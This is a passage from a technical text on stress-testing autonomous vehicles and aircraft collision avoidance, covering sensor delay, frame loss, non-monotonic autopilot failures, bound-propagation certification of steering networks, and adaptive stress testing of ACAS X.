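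Both methods gave the same verdict in every case. The formal method guarantees that the tester hasn't skipped a combination, and it generates the monitors automatically, which removes a source of mistakes. It doesn't prove that the autopilot settles in time under every sequence of noise at 35 dB, because each verdict comes from simulated flights with particular noise values. A tester who wants to put an upper bound on the failure rate at 35 dB still needs many runs at that level, as in the braking example.

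### Why delay differs from noise

Random noise shifts each reading differently, so a filter can average much of it away. Delay causes a consistent error because each reading shows an old state. In the braking example, this lengthened the stopping distance. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, add that a turning car also acts on an out-of-date heading.

In steering, delay can also make the car's own corrections dangerous. Suppose a car steers back towards the lane centre at a rate proportional to its measured distance *e* from it, but the measurement is *τ* seconds old:

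$$\frac{de}{dt} = -k\,e(t-\tau)$$

With *k* = 5 per second, the car returns smoothly as long as the delay is below about 0.07 seconds. With a longer delay, it overshoots, because when it reaches the centre its latest measurement still shows it on the right, so it keeps steering left. The swings die away as long as *kτ* is below π/2, which here is a delay of up to 0.31 seconds. Beyond that, each swing is larger than the one before, and the car leaves the lane however small its first error was. Noise has no such threshold in this simple loop. If the delay is short enough for stability, doubling the noise doubles the typical error.

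A real system can therefore appear to work at one delay and fail at the next. Weng and Yun delayed the commands of a camera-based driving network in CARLA. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the network completed at least 11 of 12 drives in every configuration. Collisions rose sharply at 150 milliseconds, and at 200 the network completed at most one drive in 12. For delays of 100 milliseconds or more, they also made the network issue commands less often, which may have caused some of the decline. They set no criterion, and even 12 drives without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 22%. The results place the boundary only roughly, between 100 and 200 milliseconds.

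Other systems decline more slowly. In *SWIFT* (2026), a driving model tested in CARLA scored 76 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50 at 500 and 11 at 1,000. The routes and scoring differ from Weng and Yun's, but the model evidently still partly worked at a delay more than twice the one at which their network failed. Three delay levels are too few to locate a boundary. In *Future-Aware Flow Planning for Safe UAV Target Following*, by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a simulated drone had no collisions in a moderately dense forest with its observations delayed by up to 300 milliseconds, so its boundary in that setting is above 300 milliseconds.

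Tests like these usually hold the delay constant, while real delays vary. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes testing a simulated copy of a small vehicle at delays from 0 to 300 milliseconds. At 27 milliseconds, the real vehicle's median camera delay, steering error was only about 10% higher than with no delay. The paper nevertheless warns that developers should compare the margin with the longest delays, not the median, because constant and bursty delays are different conditions. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) likewise argues that rare long delays often decide whether a racing car stays stable. A system that passes at constant delays up to 100 milliseconds may therefore still fail on a computer that averages 60 milliseconds but occasionally takes 300.

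### A collision monitor that receives old data

Delay affects warning systems as well as controllers. *Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) tested a collision monitor on a simulated one-tenth-scale car with six other vehicles crossing its path. The car plans its motion by solving an optimisation problem 20 times a second, with a rule for each of the other vehicles that the car must keep clear of it. For each rule, the solver calculates a *multiplier*, which measures how much easier the plan would become if the rule were slightly looser. The monitor adds up the multipliers and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A high total means the car has few ways to avoid a collision, even if no other vehicle is very close.

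Chahine and colleagues compared the monitor with a set of 15 conventional detectors based on distance, time to collision and required braking. They tuned every threshold on 500 scenarios, limiting false alarms to 10% for each detector, and then ran 2,000 new scenarios. With normal sensing, 309 of these ended in a collision that braking could still have prevented after the scenario started. The monitor warned in time in 213 of those cases, and the conventional set in 146. They then repeated the 2,000 scenarios with disturbed measurements, without retuning the thresholds.

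| Condition | Preventable collisions | Only the new monitor warned in time | Only the conventional set warned in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sensing | 309 | 85 | 18 |
| Noise | 289 | 74 | not given |
| 5% of measurements lost | 334 | 88 | not given |
| 50 ms delay | 578 | 147 | not given |
| 100 ms delay | 969 | 192 | 169 |
| 100 ms delay, noise and losses | 1,066 | 181 | 308 |

Delay raised preventable collisions far more than the other single disturbances did. At its normal speed of 3 m/s, the car travels 30 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, half the 60-centimetre radius it tries to keep clear. Reducing tyre friction by a quarter raised preventable collisions only to 402. Noise had almost no effect, but Chahine and colleagues don't state how strong it was, so this result doesn't show that the car tolerates noise well. Lost measurements also had little effect. If the car reuses the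 previous measurement whenever one is missing, a 5% loss adds less than 3 milliseconds of delay on average, which could explain this.

Combining the changes caused 92 more preventable collisions than the sum of their separate effects would predict. As with delay and noise in the braking example, measuring each limit separately would overstate what the car can tolerate.

Old data also changed which warning system was better. With normal sensing, the new monitor gave timely warning of 67 more collisions than the conventional set. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, its lead fell to 23, and in the combined condition it was behind by 127. Chahine and colleagues fairly describe the two as strongly complementary when the data are poor, but someone choosing between them would have to know how old the measurements will be.

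The study set its pass criterion in advance. With 95% confidence, the new monitor had to be the only one to warn in time in more than 0.5% of all scenarios. It passed under every disturbance, so the tests located no boundary. However, this criterion becomes easier to meet as the car drives worse. The share rose from 4.25% with normal sensing to 9.6% with a 100-millisecond delay, because there were three times as many collisions to warn about. Chahine and colleagues also report the share of preventable collisions in which only the new monitor warned in time, and this fell from 27.5% to 19.8%. A stepped test of the monitor should base its criterion on the share of preventable collisions, and it would need more than two delay levels.

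With normal sensing, Chahine and colleagues re-ran the 85 cases that only the new monitor had caught, braked fully at the alarm, and avoided 82 of the collisions. They didn't repeat this test with delayed measurements, and they give no false-alarm rates for the disturbed conditions.

### Lost frames and the manoeuvre

Delay can turn into missing data when software discards measurements that arrive too late. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) tested driving software on a real in-car computer connected to the CARLA simulator. They delayed camera frames, and any frame too late for the software to use counted as lost. The table gives the percentage of successful drives at four rates of frame loss. The paper sets no minimum success rate, so the last column applies one of 90%.

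| Manoeuvre | 1% lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost | Boundary at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 | Above 10% lost |
| Sharp turn | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 | Between 5% and 10% |
| Overtaking | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 | Between 1% and 2% |

A single frame-loss limit for the whole system would be misleading. A limit of 5% would suit following and turning, but the car would fail about a quarter of its overtaking attempts. Yuan and Kurdahi attribute the difference to overtaking's dependence on sensing that is consistent over time. The cameras deliver ten frames a second, so one lost frame leaves a gap of 200 milliseconds. Little changes in that time when the car follows a vehicle at a similar speed, but the distances between vehicles can change quickly during a lane change. If losses are independent, a 10% loss rate also removes two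 frames in a row about every ten seconds.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj's noise study found almost the opposite ranking, with passing among the manoeuvres that tolerated the most camera noise. The driving models differ, and theirs never controlled the car, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a manoeuvre that tolerates noisy images may not tolerate missing ones, so a tester needs a separate limit for each.

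The brackets in the table also depend on the success criterion and on how the tests are written. Yuan and Kurdahi compared the manually prepared tests above with tests from FaultGene, a tool that uses a language model to write fault tests. With a 90% success criterion, both sets give the same three brackets. At 95%, the first failure occurs one level lower with the generated tests than with the manual ones for overtaking and for sharp turns.

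In all these studies, the tester chose the delay or the loss rate, but in traffic the scene can cause both. In *ADPerf* (2025), Pham, Costa and colleagues simulated a lane change with Autoware, an open-source driving system that discards laser-scanner frames if they take more than 100 milliseconds to process. In the original scene, 13.8% of frames were late, and the car completed the manoeuvre in 30 seconds. When the researchers added four vehicles in the next lane, late frames rose to 23%, and the car stopped and never changed lanes, even when it was safe.

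They traced the failure to the tracking module. The object detector was as accurate as before, but when enough frames were missing, the tracking module deleted vehicles that were still there. A deleted vehicle came back as a new one with no history, so the software predicted its path badly. The car had to replan repeatedly because these predictions didn't match what it observed, and the heavy computation froze it.

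This was a single demonstration with two traffic levels, so it doesn't locate a boundary. The original, successful drive already lost more frames than the harshest level in Yuan and Kurdahi's table, so a scale that ends at 10% may be too short. The demonstration also shows a weakness in raising the delay while holding traffic fixed, because a car that passes with a 100-millisecond delay on a quiet road may always have a longer delay on a busy one.

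## When a harder test passes and an easier one fails

A tester who reports "passed at level 5" usually wants readers to conclude that the system is safe at levels 1 to 4 and at every setting in between. That conclusion depends on monotonicity even if the tester ran every level, because the settings between them are still untested.

The assumption is reasonable for many stressors. In the braking example, a longer delay always uses more distance. Learned systems are less predictable. Zongo and Wei's filtered drones came too close to each other more often with perfect position data than with data that was up to 15 metres off, although the difference could have been due to chance. Such reversals can easily happen by chance when there are few runs. If a car fails 10% of its drives at level 3 and 20% at level 5, a tester who runs one drive at each level has an 8% chance of seeing it fail the easier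 test and pass the harder one.

Lambertenghi and colleagues did not test their real car at lower levels of the 21 camera disturbances it passed at level 5. Steering errors on their recorded drive give some idea of how risky it was to skip those levels. The error grew clearly with the level for about three-quarters of the camera disturbances. But it shrank with an edge-detection filter, so level 5 disturbed the steering least, and it peaked at a middle level with simulated lightning. The car passed level 5 on the road with both, yet at their worst levels they changed the steering more (0.81 and 0.85) than glass blur did at any level (0.50 at most), and glass blur made the car fail at level 3. Errors on the recording predicted road failures poorly, so the car might well have passed the lower levels of these two disturbances too, but its passes at level 5 are little reason to think so.

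### A steering network between clear air and fog

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) used calculations to look for failures between test levels. They trained small networks to steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 in CARLA on two roads, a highway loop and an arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network on clear images only (the clear-trained network) and another on clear, fog, night and low-sun images (the mixed-trained network). The networks only steer, and separate software holds the speed at 8.94 m/s (20 mph).

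At each of many places along the road, Ghalan and colleagues captured one clear image and one image of the same view in the full condition. They then defined every strength in between as a blend:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{cond}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

At *s* = 0 the image is clear, and at *s* = 1 the fog, darkness or low sun is at full strength.

The safety criterion is that no part of the car leaves its lane. The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car 2.164, which leaves (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres on either side. To turn this distance into a limit on steering, Ghalan and colleagues suppose that the steering is wrong by a constant angle Δδ for *T* seconds. The error turns the car gradually, so the sideways drift grows with the square of the time:

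$$y(T) = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

Here *v* is the speed and *L* is the wheelbase, 3.005 metres. They set *T* to 1.85 seconds, based on the steering error at which the car began to leave its lane on the highway. They used the same *T* on the arterial. A drift of 0.668 metres then corresponds to a steering error of about 0.84 degrees. The network expresses steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the tolerance is 0.0120.

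They compare this tolerance with the *steering bias*, the difference between the network's steering on the disturbed image and on the clear one, averaged over the lap. The biases below are multiples of the tolerance, so anything above 1 fails.

### How bound propagation covers a whole range

Running the network at ten strengths doesn't show how it behaves at the strengths in between. *Bound propagation* instead calculates the most the steering can change over a range of *s*. It uses the trained weights to calculate the range of values each layer can produce, starting from the range of possible images and ending with the steering command.

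A toy network with two neurons shows how this works. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the steering is

$$\text{steering}(s) = \max(0,\,2s) - \max(0,\,4s-2)$$

This is 0 at *s* = 0 and *s* = 1 but 1 at *s* = 0.5, so a tester who tries only the two ends sees no effect.

Over the whole range, the second neuron's input runs from −2 to 2, and its output bends where the input crosses zero. Bound propagation replaces the bent line with two straight lines, one never above it and one never below it. If the lower line is zero, the upper bound on the steering is 2*s*, and therefore at most 2, which is correct but twice the true maximum. Cutting the range at *s* = 0.5 makes the bound exactly 1, because neither half contains a bend.

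Ghalan and colleagues used an established version of the method called CROWN and cut the range into 16 pieces at each place. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the tolerance. A bound can be too wide but never too narrow, so a bound below the tolerance is a guarantee for every image in the range, while one above it may be a false alarm. They call a case certified when the bound stays within the tolerance even if the strength varies from place to place along the road.

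They note that ten strengths at each of the arterial's 133 places make 10¹³³ combinations, too many to drive or sample. But their criterion doesn't require sampling them. The bias is an average, so its maximum is the average of the maxima at each place, and a tester could find the worst of all 10¹³³ combinations by running the network on 1,330 images. The bound has the advantage of also covering the strengths between those ten.

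### Worse at half strength

On the highway, no constant strength was worse than the full condition in any of the six combinations of network and condition. Testing only in full fog, night and low sun would have found every failure that a constant strength can cause. On the arterial, the worst strength was far from the full condition in four of the six combinations. The table shows the four that Ghalan and colleagues discuss in detail.

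| Arterial case | Laps at full strength | Bias at full strength | Worst bias at one constant strength | Worst bias if strength varies along the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | Left the lane | 0.69 | 1.01, at *s* = 0.41 | Not given |
| Clear-trained, low sun | Left the lane | 0.37 | 1.87, at *s* = 0.60 | Not given |
| Mixed-trained, fog | Passed | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1.179 |
| Mixed-trained, night | Passed | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1.210, to the other side |

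In low sun, the clear-trained network's bias at *s* = 0.60 was five times its bias at full strength. Someone who calculated the bias only at full strength would have approved both clear-trained cases.

The two mixed-trained cases passed every lap, yet neither could be certified. A lap in CARLA has the same fog or darkness along the whole road, and no constant strength takes the bias above 1. But if the strength can change from place to place, someone could choose light fog wherever light fog pulls the steering left and heavy fog wherever heavy fog pulls it left, so that the pulls add up instead of cancelling. Ghalan and colleagues found particular patterns of strength that take the bias past the tolerance, so these failures aren't false alarms from a loose bound.

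Real fog comes in banks, but the worst pattern has to match this particular network's weaknesses at every measured place, about 14 metres apart. Ghalan and colleagues didn't estimate how likely such a pattern is, and CARLA's weather settings can't reproduce it. The two results are therefore a reason for caution about patchy fog, but they aren't evidence that the car would leave its lane in it.

They attribute the difference in results to the roads themselves, after checking whether network size, image resolution or random variation in training could explain it. The arterial's tightest curves have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway. If they are right, the result of a monotonicity check on one road doesn't carry over to another.

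### Why the calculation needs a drive to back it up

Ghalan and colleagues call their evidence of failures between test cases preliminary. They drove no laps at intermediate strength. In both arterial cases with clear-trained networks, the car also left its lane at full strength, so both networks would have failed an ordinary driving test in full fog or low sun. The study therefore contains no example of the dangerous case of a car driving safely at full strength but leaving its lane at a lower strength.

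The full-strength laps also raise doubts about the criterion. In full fog, the clear-trained network's bias was 0.69, well within tolerance, but the car left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the larger bias at *s* = 0.41. That bias arises only in thinner fog, so it can't have caused the failures in full fog.

The averaging is a more likely cause. The tolerance is for an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, while the bias is an average over about three and a half minutes of driving. If the network steers left by twice the tolerance for ten seconds, the car leaves its lane, but the lap average rises by only about 0.09. A similar pull to the right elsewhere in the lap cancels that increase. Ghalan and colleagues had a good reason to average, since judging networks by their worst image rejected some that drove well. Averaging over a few seconds might avoid both problems.

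The fog result is also very close to the limit. The tolerance depends on the square of *T*, so shortening *T* from 1.85 to about 1.84 seconds would bring 1.01 down to the limit. The low-sun result is much further from the limit and would exceed the tolerance for any *T* above about 1.35 seconds.

Blending clear and foggy images also makes a poor copy of thin fog, because real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. Suppose full fog leaves 80% of the contrast of a nearby lane marking and 1% of a distant one. Fog half as dense would leave about 89% and 10%. A half-and-half blend leaves 90% and about 50%, so it shows the network far more of the road ahead than real thin fog would. Ghalan and colleagues had already rejected a mathematical fog model because their network reacted much more strongly to it than to CARLA's fog, even though the images matched fairly well. The network could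 also react differently to blends than to thin fog. CARLA can render fog at intermediate densities, so a few laps at each density would test this directly.

A certificate also doesn't establish that the system is safe overall, because it covers only the change in steering that the disturbance causes and leaves out any error the network makes on clear images. On the arterial, the mixed-trained network received a certificate in low sun, even though its worst drift there was 2.19 feet (0.668 metres), which used all the available room. At night it drifted only 1.00 foot but did not receive a certificate.

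### Autopilots that crash when they have more room

Stronger evidence of non-monotonic behaviour comes from tests of complete driving systems, in which the car actually passed a harder test and crashed in an easier one. Tighter traffic makes these tests harder, with no added noise or delay.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and those of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. In one test, Apollo waits at a yield sign to join a main road. Another car is approaching, 90 metres from the merge point, and a vehicle is stopped somewhere beyond that point. More free road before the stopped vehicle should make the task easier, because any manoeuvre that is safe with 30 metres of free road is also safe with 90.

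Apollo merged safely with 5 to 30 metres free and waited safely with 35 to 85 metres. With 90 metres or more, it pulled out just as the other car reached the merge point and hit its side. A tester who started with the tightest gap Apollo could use and stopped when it passed would have declared all the larger gaps safe. Apollo would have failed the first level of a test that started with the largest gap and narrowed it in steps.

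Chance doesn't explain this reversal, because Li and colleagues switched off Apollo's multithreading, which can make its behaviour vary between runs, and fixed the random settings of the simulators' own autopilots.

In another merging test, the researchers could trace the cause. Apollo controlled both moving cars. The first approached at 15 m/s and, for most positions of the stopped vehicle, went first when the other car was 65 to 80 metres away. It let the other car pass when that car was 90 to 150 metres away. From further away, the other car had time to shift sideways within its lane and drive past. From closer, it didn't have time, so it stopped and the first car went. Each decision makes some sense on its own, but together they reverse the expected result, which is that a car yields to nearby traffic and goes ahead of distant traffic.

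*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) added four autopilots built on neural networks: InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. Li and colleagues call an autopilot *rational* if passing a harder test implies passing every easier one, and they point out that most test methods assume autopilots are rational. Five of the eight autopilots were not. All four neural autopilots crashed or broke a safety rule in an easier case after passing a harder one, in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases in the affected scenarios. Of the other four, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of its lane changes.

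These rates may be too low. Apollo's eight crashes in the merging test with 90 metres or more of free road fit the definition, but the 2025 paper appears to count them as failures of the switch from waiting to going. A lack of reversals can also be uninformative. Autoware, for example, never changed lanes, so it had no harder lane change to pass.

### Starting in the middle of a manoeuvre

Testers make a related assumption when they treat a successful run as evidence that the autopilot would also succeed if it started from any moment within that run. For example, if a car brakes from 20 m/s and stops before an obstacle, they would expect a car starting at 15 m/s, from the point where the first car had slowed to that speed, to stop in time too. Li and colleagues call an autopilot *determinate* if this kind of inference holds. In the 2024 measurements, it failed for three of the four autopilots.

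| Autopilot | Distance left on reaching 15 m/s while braking from 20 m/s | Distance needed when braking starts at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 20.4 m | 31.7 m |
| Autoware | 23.6 m | 29.8 m |
| Carla | 13.8 m | 15.8 m |

Only LGSVL braked consistently. In the larger study, seven of the eight autopilots failed the same check for braking, and all eight failed a similar check for acceleration.

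Li and colleagues attribute the braking result to the braking rate, which depends on how long the car has been braking. Apollo builds up its braking force gradually, so a car that has slowed from 20 m/s is braking hard when it reaches 15, while a car that starts at 15 has barely begun. The two cars have the same speed and position but different brake pressure. Braking can also fail this check even when it is monotonic in speed. Apollo needs 50.0 metres to stop from 20 m/s and 31.7 from 15, so at a fixed distance the slower start is always easier.

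Starting a simulation halfway through a manoeuvre, as testers often do to save time, can mislead. In one intersection test, the Carla autopilot started at 5.0 m/s, accelerated and crossed safely ahead of an approaching car. Partway through, it had travelled 2.7 metres and reached 6.3 m/s, with the other car 20.75 metres from the crossing. When Li and colleagues started a new test from those values, the autopilot accelerated less and collided. If a tester switches on a delay or a burst of noise mid-scene, the result may likewise depend on what the car was doing beforehand, so the scene needs a normal run-up.

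### Checking below the boundary

The simplest remedy is to use finer steps. Five equal steps of *s* in the steering study would include 0.4 and 0.6, almost exactly where the two biases peaked. If the blends are right, a stepped test from the mild end would have met the low-sun peak at its third level. In the braking example, adding levels at 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 seconds requires another 897 clean runs, and the tester has to include these levels in the list from the start. Finer steps find a bad band only if it is wider than the gap between levels. Li and colleagues began with steps of 40 metres and added settings where the autopilot switched from waiting to going, which took 14,506 test cases in all. This method is efficient, but it can miss a crash zone that lies entirely between two settings with the same result.

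Testing past the first fail takes far fewer runs. For the braking car, it adds only about 80 on average, provided the tester uses the extra levels as a warning and makes no claim about their safety. A pass after a fail shows that the scale doesn't order the tests by difficulty. The tester can then no longer assume that the gaps between the milder levels are safe, and should run more tests there.

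A tester can also draw severities at random below the last pass. If the car always fails in a band that covers 5% of the range, 59 random runs have a 95% chance of hitting it. Twenty evenly spaced runs would be certain to hit it, so random draws need more runs to find this kind of failure. However, they provide a statistical guarantee that doesn't depend on the band's width. If 299 random runs all pass, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the average failure rate over the range is at most 1%. The car could still fail often in one band despite a low average. If it fails 10% of the time in that same 5% of the range and never elsewhere, the average is only 0.5%, and the tester needs 598 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

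Apollo's crash zone was narrow as well. With plenty of free road ahead, it waited when the approaching car was 85 metres away, crashed at 90 and merged safely at 95. The zone is less than 10 metres wide in a 320-metre range, so a tester picking distances at random would need at least 95 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Formal bounds leave no gaps between levels, and Ghalan and colleagues needed only a few minutes per case on one graphics processor, about as long as driving it in simulation. But the tester needs the trained weights, a way to describe the disturbance as a mathematical range, and a network small enough to analyse. Their networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons, and they had to leave out rain because CARLA draws it partly at random. As the full-strength laps showed, the tester also needs a rule that correctly relates the network's steering to the car's motion.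 For now, the method seems most useful for choosing which strength to drive next. A tester without the tools could get a similar hint by running the network on images at a hundred strengths and looking for a peak.

The same approach helps with real cars, where every extra level takes more driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues made 119 runs in their road tests, and the whole study took more than 48 hours of driving. Testing the edge filter and the lightning, which had already stood out in the recording, at four lower levels each would have added only eight runs.

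Developers could also make monotonicity a design requirement. Li and colleagues show that if an autopilot is rational and determinate, and its braking and acceleration change consistently with speed, a tester can cover a simple merge or crossing with a few tests near the limit. Developers can make conventional software determinate fairly easily by having it calculate each next movement only from the current state. Li and colleagues find it hard to imagine how a developer could guarantee rationality by design in networks that turn sensor data directly into driving commands.

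## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the most likely failure

Most of the tests so far had a scale, such as metres of position error or the percentage of lost frames. Some failures depend on timing instead. Two aircraft may pass each other safely on most days but nearly collide on another because one pilot starts to descend a few seconds later than usual while the other is turning. Such combinations have no obvious order from mild to harsh, and there are far too many to run them all. Adaptive stress testing (AST), which searches for the most likely failure, was developed in response to this problem.

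Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes TCAS's logic as a large set of hand-written rules that are hard to change without side effects and that produce too many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace. Its successor, ACAS X, chooses each instruction from a table of penalty scores computed in advance. Lee and colleagues obtained ACAS X prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and searched for ways to make them fail.

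A failure here is a near mid-air collision, or near miss, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these near misses would be an actual collision.

### Why random encounters are not enough

Engineers usually test collision avoidance by drawing random encounters from a statistical model of air traffic, fitted to months of radar records, and counting the near misses. This works well for comparing near-miss rates. In one set of about 6 million simulated encounters that Lee and colleagues report, ACAS X had a near miss in 0.0174% and TCAS in 0.0218%. That is roughly 1,040 near misses against 1,300, enough to show that ACAS X did better.

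Random sampling is a slow way to find out how the failures happen, because at that rate an engineer sees one near miss in every 5,700 encounters. It becomes impractical for rarer failures. If the probability of failure is one in a billion, as in an example from Katz and colleagues, the engineer needs billions of encounters to estimate it reliably.

Failures that need several things to go wrong in order are especially hard to find by chance. Suppose a near miss needs five particular pilot actions in a row, each with a 1-in-20 chance. Random sampling has to get all five right in the same run, which happens about once in 3.2 million runs. A search that could recognise each correct action as soon as it occurred would keep it and vary only what came next, so it would need about 100 tries. Real searches get much weaker hints, but they also build on partial progress.

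### How the search scores a run

AST treats the simulator, with the system under test inside it, as a black box. At each time step the search chooses a disturbance, such as a change in a pilot's rate of climb. The simulator moves forward one step and returns three things: how probable that disturbance was, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the run came to one. In the language of reinforcement learning, the disturbances are the actions, and the learner plays against the system under test. Its aim is

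$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

where *x* is a disturbance, *s* is the state of the simulation and *E* is the set of failure states. Without the condition on the right, the best answer would be an ordinary, uneventful flight.

Reinforcement learning adds rewards up, whereas the probability of a sequence is a product. Lee and colleagues therefore use logarithms, since the sequence with the largest sum of logarithms also has the largest product:

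$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

*R_E* is a non-negative constant, and *d* is the miss distance, which here is the distance between the aircraft at their closest approach. A tester with no useful measure of distance can replace −*d* with a large fixed penalty. Koren and colleagues give a fixed penalty for ending safely and optionally add a distance term.

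In this example, another aircraft is 250 feet above ours, and the two will pass in three steps. In each step, the other pilot flies level with probability 0.89, descends 100 feet with probability 0.10, or descends 200 feet with probability 0.01. Our collision avoidance system detects the first descent and signals our pilot to descend too. Our pilot takes one step to react and then descends 100 feet per step, so we descend 100 feet before the aircraft pass only if the other pilot starts descending in the first step. A final gap under 100 feet is a near miss. *R_E* is 0 and *d* is the final gap in feet.

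| Other aircraft's three moves | Probability | Sum of logs | Final gap | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, level, level | 0.705 | −0.35 | 250 ft | −250.35 |
| Level, level, down 100 | 0.079 | −2.54 | 150 ft | −152.54 |
| Down 100, down 100, level | 0.0089 | −4.72 | 150 ft | −154.72 |
| Level, level, down 200 | 0.0079 | −4.84 | 50 ft, near miss | −4.84 |
| Level, down 100, down 100 | 0.0089 | −4.72 | 50 ft, near miss | −4.72 |

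The last row has the best score of all 27 possible sequences. Two gentle descents late in the encounter are slightly more likely than a single steep descent. The same two descents one step earlier are just as likely but harmless, because our aircraft has time to respond.

The distance term guides the search before it has found any failure. Neither of the first two rows is a near miss, but the second scores about 98 points better, which steers the search towards late descents. The penalty for ending safely has to outweigh the sum of logs for any failure the tester wants to find, so the units of *d* matter. If the tester measured *d* in nautical miles, 250 feet would be 0.04, the uneventful flight would score −0.39, and the search would return it as the best result.

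### Searching with random seeds

A computer can check 27 sequences in an instant. The simulated aircraft encounters last up to 50 steps of one second, and the disturbances can take any value within a range. Lee and colleagues explore them with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play Go. The tree records the disturbances tried so far, with the first step at the root and later steps on the branches. Each run of the simulator has three stages:

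1. Starting at the root, the search follows existing branches, usually the most promising ones.
2. When it reaches a point that the tree doesn't yet contain, it adds that point.
3. It completes the run with random disturbances and uses the score to update the average of every branch it followed.

To choose among the branches at a point, the search takes the one with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

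where *Q* is the branch's average score, *n* is the number of visits to that branch and *N* is the number of visits to the point. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. With *c* = 100, the value in the experiments, a branch that averages −1,500 after 40 visits gets −1,469, and one that averages −1,560 after only 4 visits gets −1,463. The search tries the second, although its average is worse.

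With continuous disturbances, the search could keep adding new branches without revisiting any. Lee and colleagues therefore limit a point with *N* visits to about 0.5*N*^0.85 branches, which gives the root at most about 320 after 2,000 runs. If the search spread its visits evenly, each of those branches would get about six, and the tree would cover only the first few seconds of the encounter. The search goes deeper along the best branches, but most of each run is still completed at random. The program therefore also saves the best complete run it has seen, in case that run was partly the result of a lucky random completion.

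Tree search has to return to earlier points in an encounter, which was difficult with ACAS X because the FAA supplied it as compiled software with hidden internal state. Lee and colleagues could not save the state at second 12, for example, and restore it later. They solved this by controlling the simulator's random number generator. A *seed* is a number that sets the generator's starting point, and the same seed always produces the same random draws. At each step, the search chooses a seed instead of choosing the disturbance directly. To return to second 12, it restarts the encounter and replays the first 12 seeds.

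This needs very little access to the simulator, and because each seed draws from the assumed distribution, the search can't produce a manoeuvre that the model rules out. The drawback is that consecutive seeds give unrelated manoeuvres, so the search can keep a good disturbance or draw a new one, but it can't adjust one gradually.

### What the search found in the prototype

Lee and colleagues took 100 starting positions for two aircraft from the radar-based model and ran 2,000 simulations from each. Both aircraft carried ACAS X. The sensors had no errors, and the pilots obeyed every instruction, responding after five seconds to the first and three seconds to later ones. The search controlled how the pilots flew when no instruction applied, and could still vary their turns and airspeed when one did. It found a near miss from 18 of the 100 starting positions. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations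 per starting position, it found a near miss from 25 of 100.

They then gave tree search and random sampling equal time on the same laptop, up to about 2,500 seconds per starting position. Tree search found more near misses as the time increased, and random sampling found none. This is strong evidence that tree search is better at finding failures. But the search chose the pilots' behaviour to cause near misses, so the results don't mean that ACAS X fails in 18% of encounters.

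Random sampling found no near misses, which is slightly surprising. The main experiment used 200,000 runs, and at the 0.0174% rate from the large comparison, that many random runs would contain about 35 near misses. If random sampling had a similar number of runs, near misses must have been rarer in this set-up, perhaps because the sensors were perfect and the pilots obedient.

Many of the near misses involved the aircraft crossing altitudes at the wrong moment. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft swapped heights during the five seconds the pilot took to react. The pilot then began climbing towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed the instruction, the pilot again took time to react, and the near miss came 36 seconds into the encounter. Increasing the pilot's delay in steps could show that longer delays are worse, but would be unlikely to reveal this sequence.

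Other near misses began with a pilot manoeuvring the wrong way before complying, a fast turn that shortened the time available, or a sudden climb or descent just as the aircraft were about to pass. Most had several causes.

The three-aircraft tests exposed a flaw in the design. To stop two aircraft from both climbing, each sends the other a message that rules out one direction. With three aircraft, these pairwise messages can conflict. In some encounters, all three received conflicting messages, and ACAS X instructed them all to fly at the same vertical rate, so they kept closing without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew about the problem, but the search found it without using information about how the messages worked, which is good evidence that the method can find real design flaws.

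Lee and colleagues consider most of the other failures extremely unlikely in practice. The sudden manoeuvres are probably even rarer than their model implies, because ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it gives any instruction, and the simulator left out the effect of those warnings. A designer could make ACAS X intervene earlier to prevent such cases, but it would then interrupt many safe flights. To decide whether that is worthwhile, the designer needs to know how often each kind of encounter occurs.

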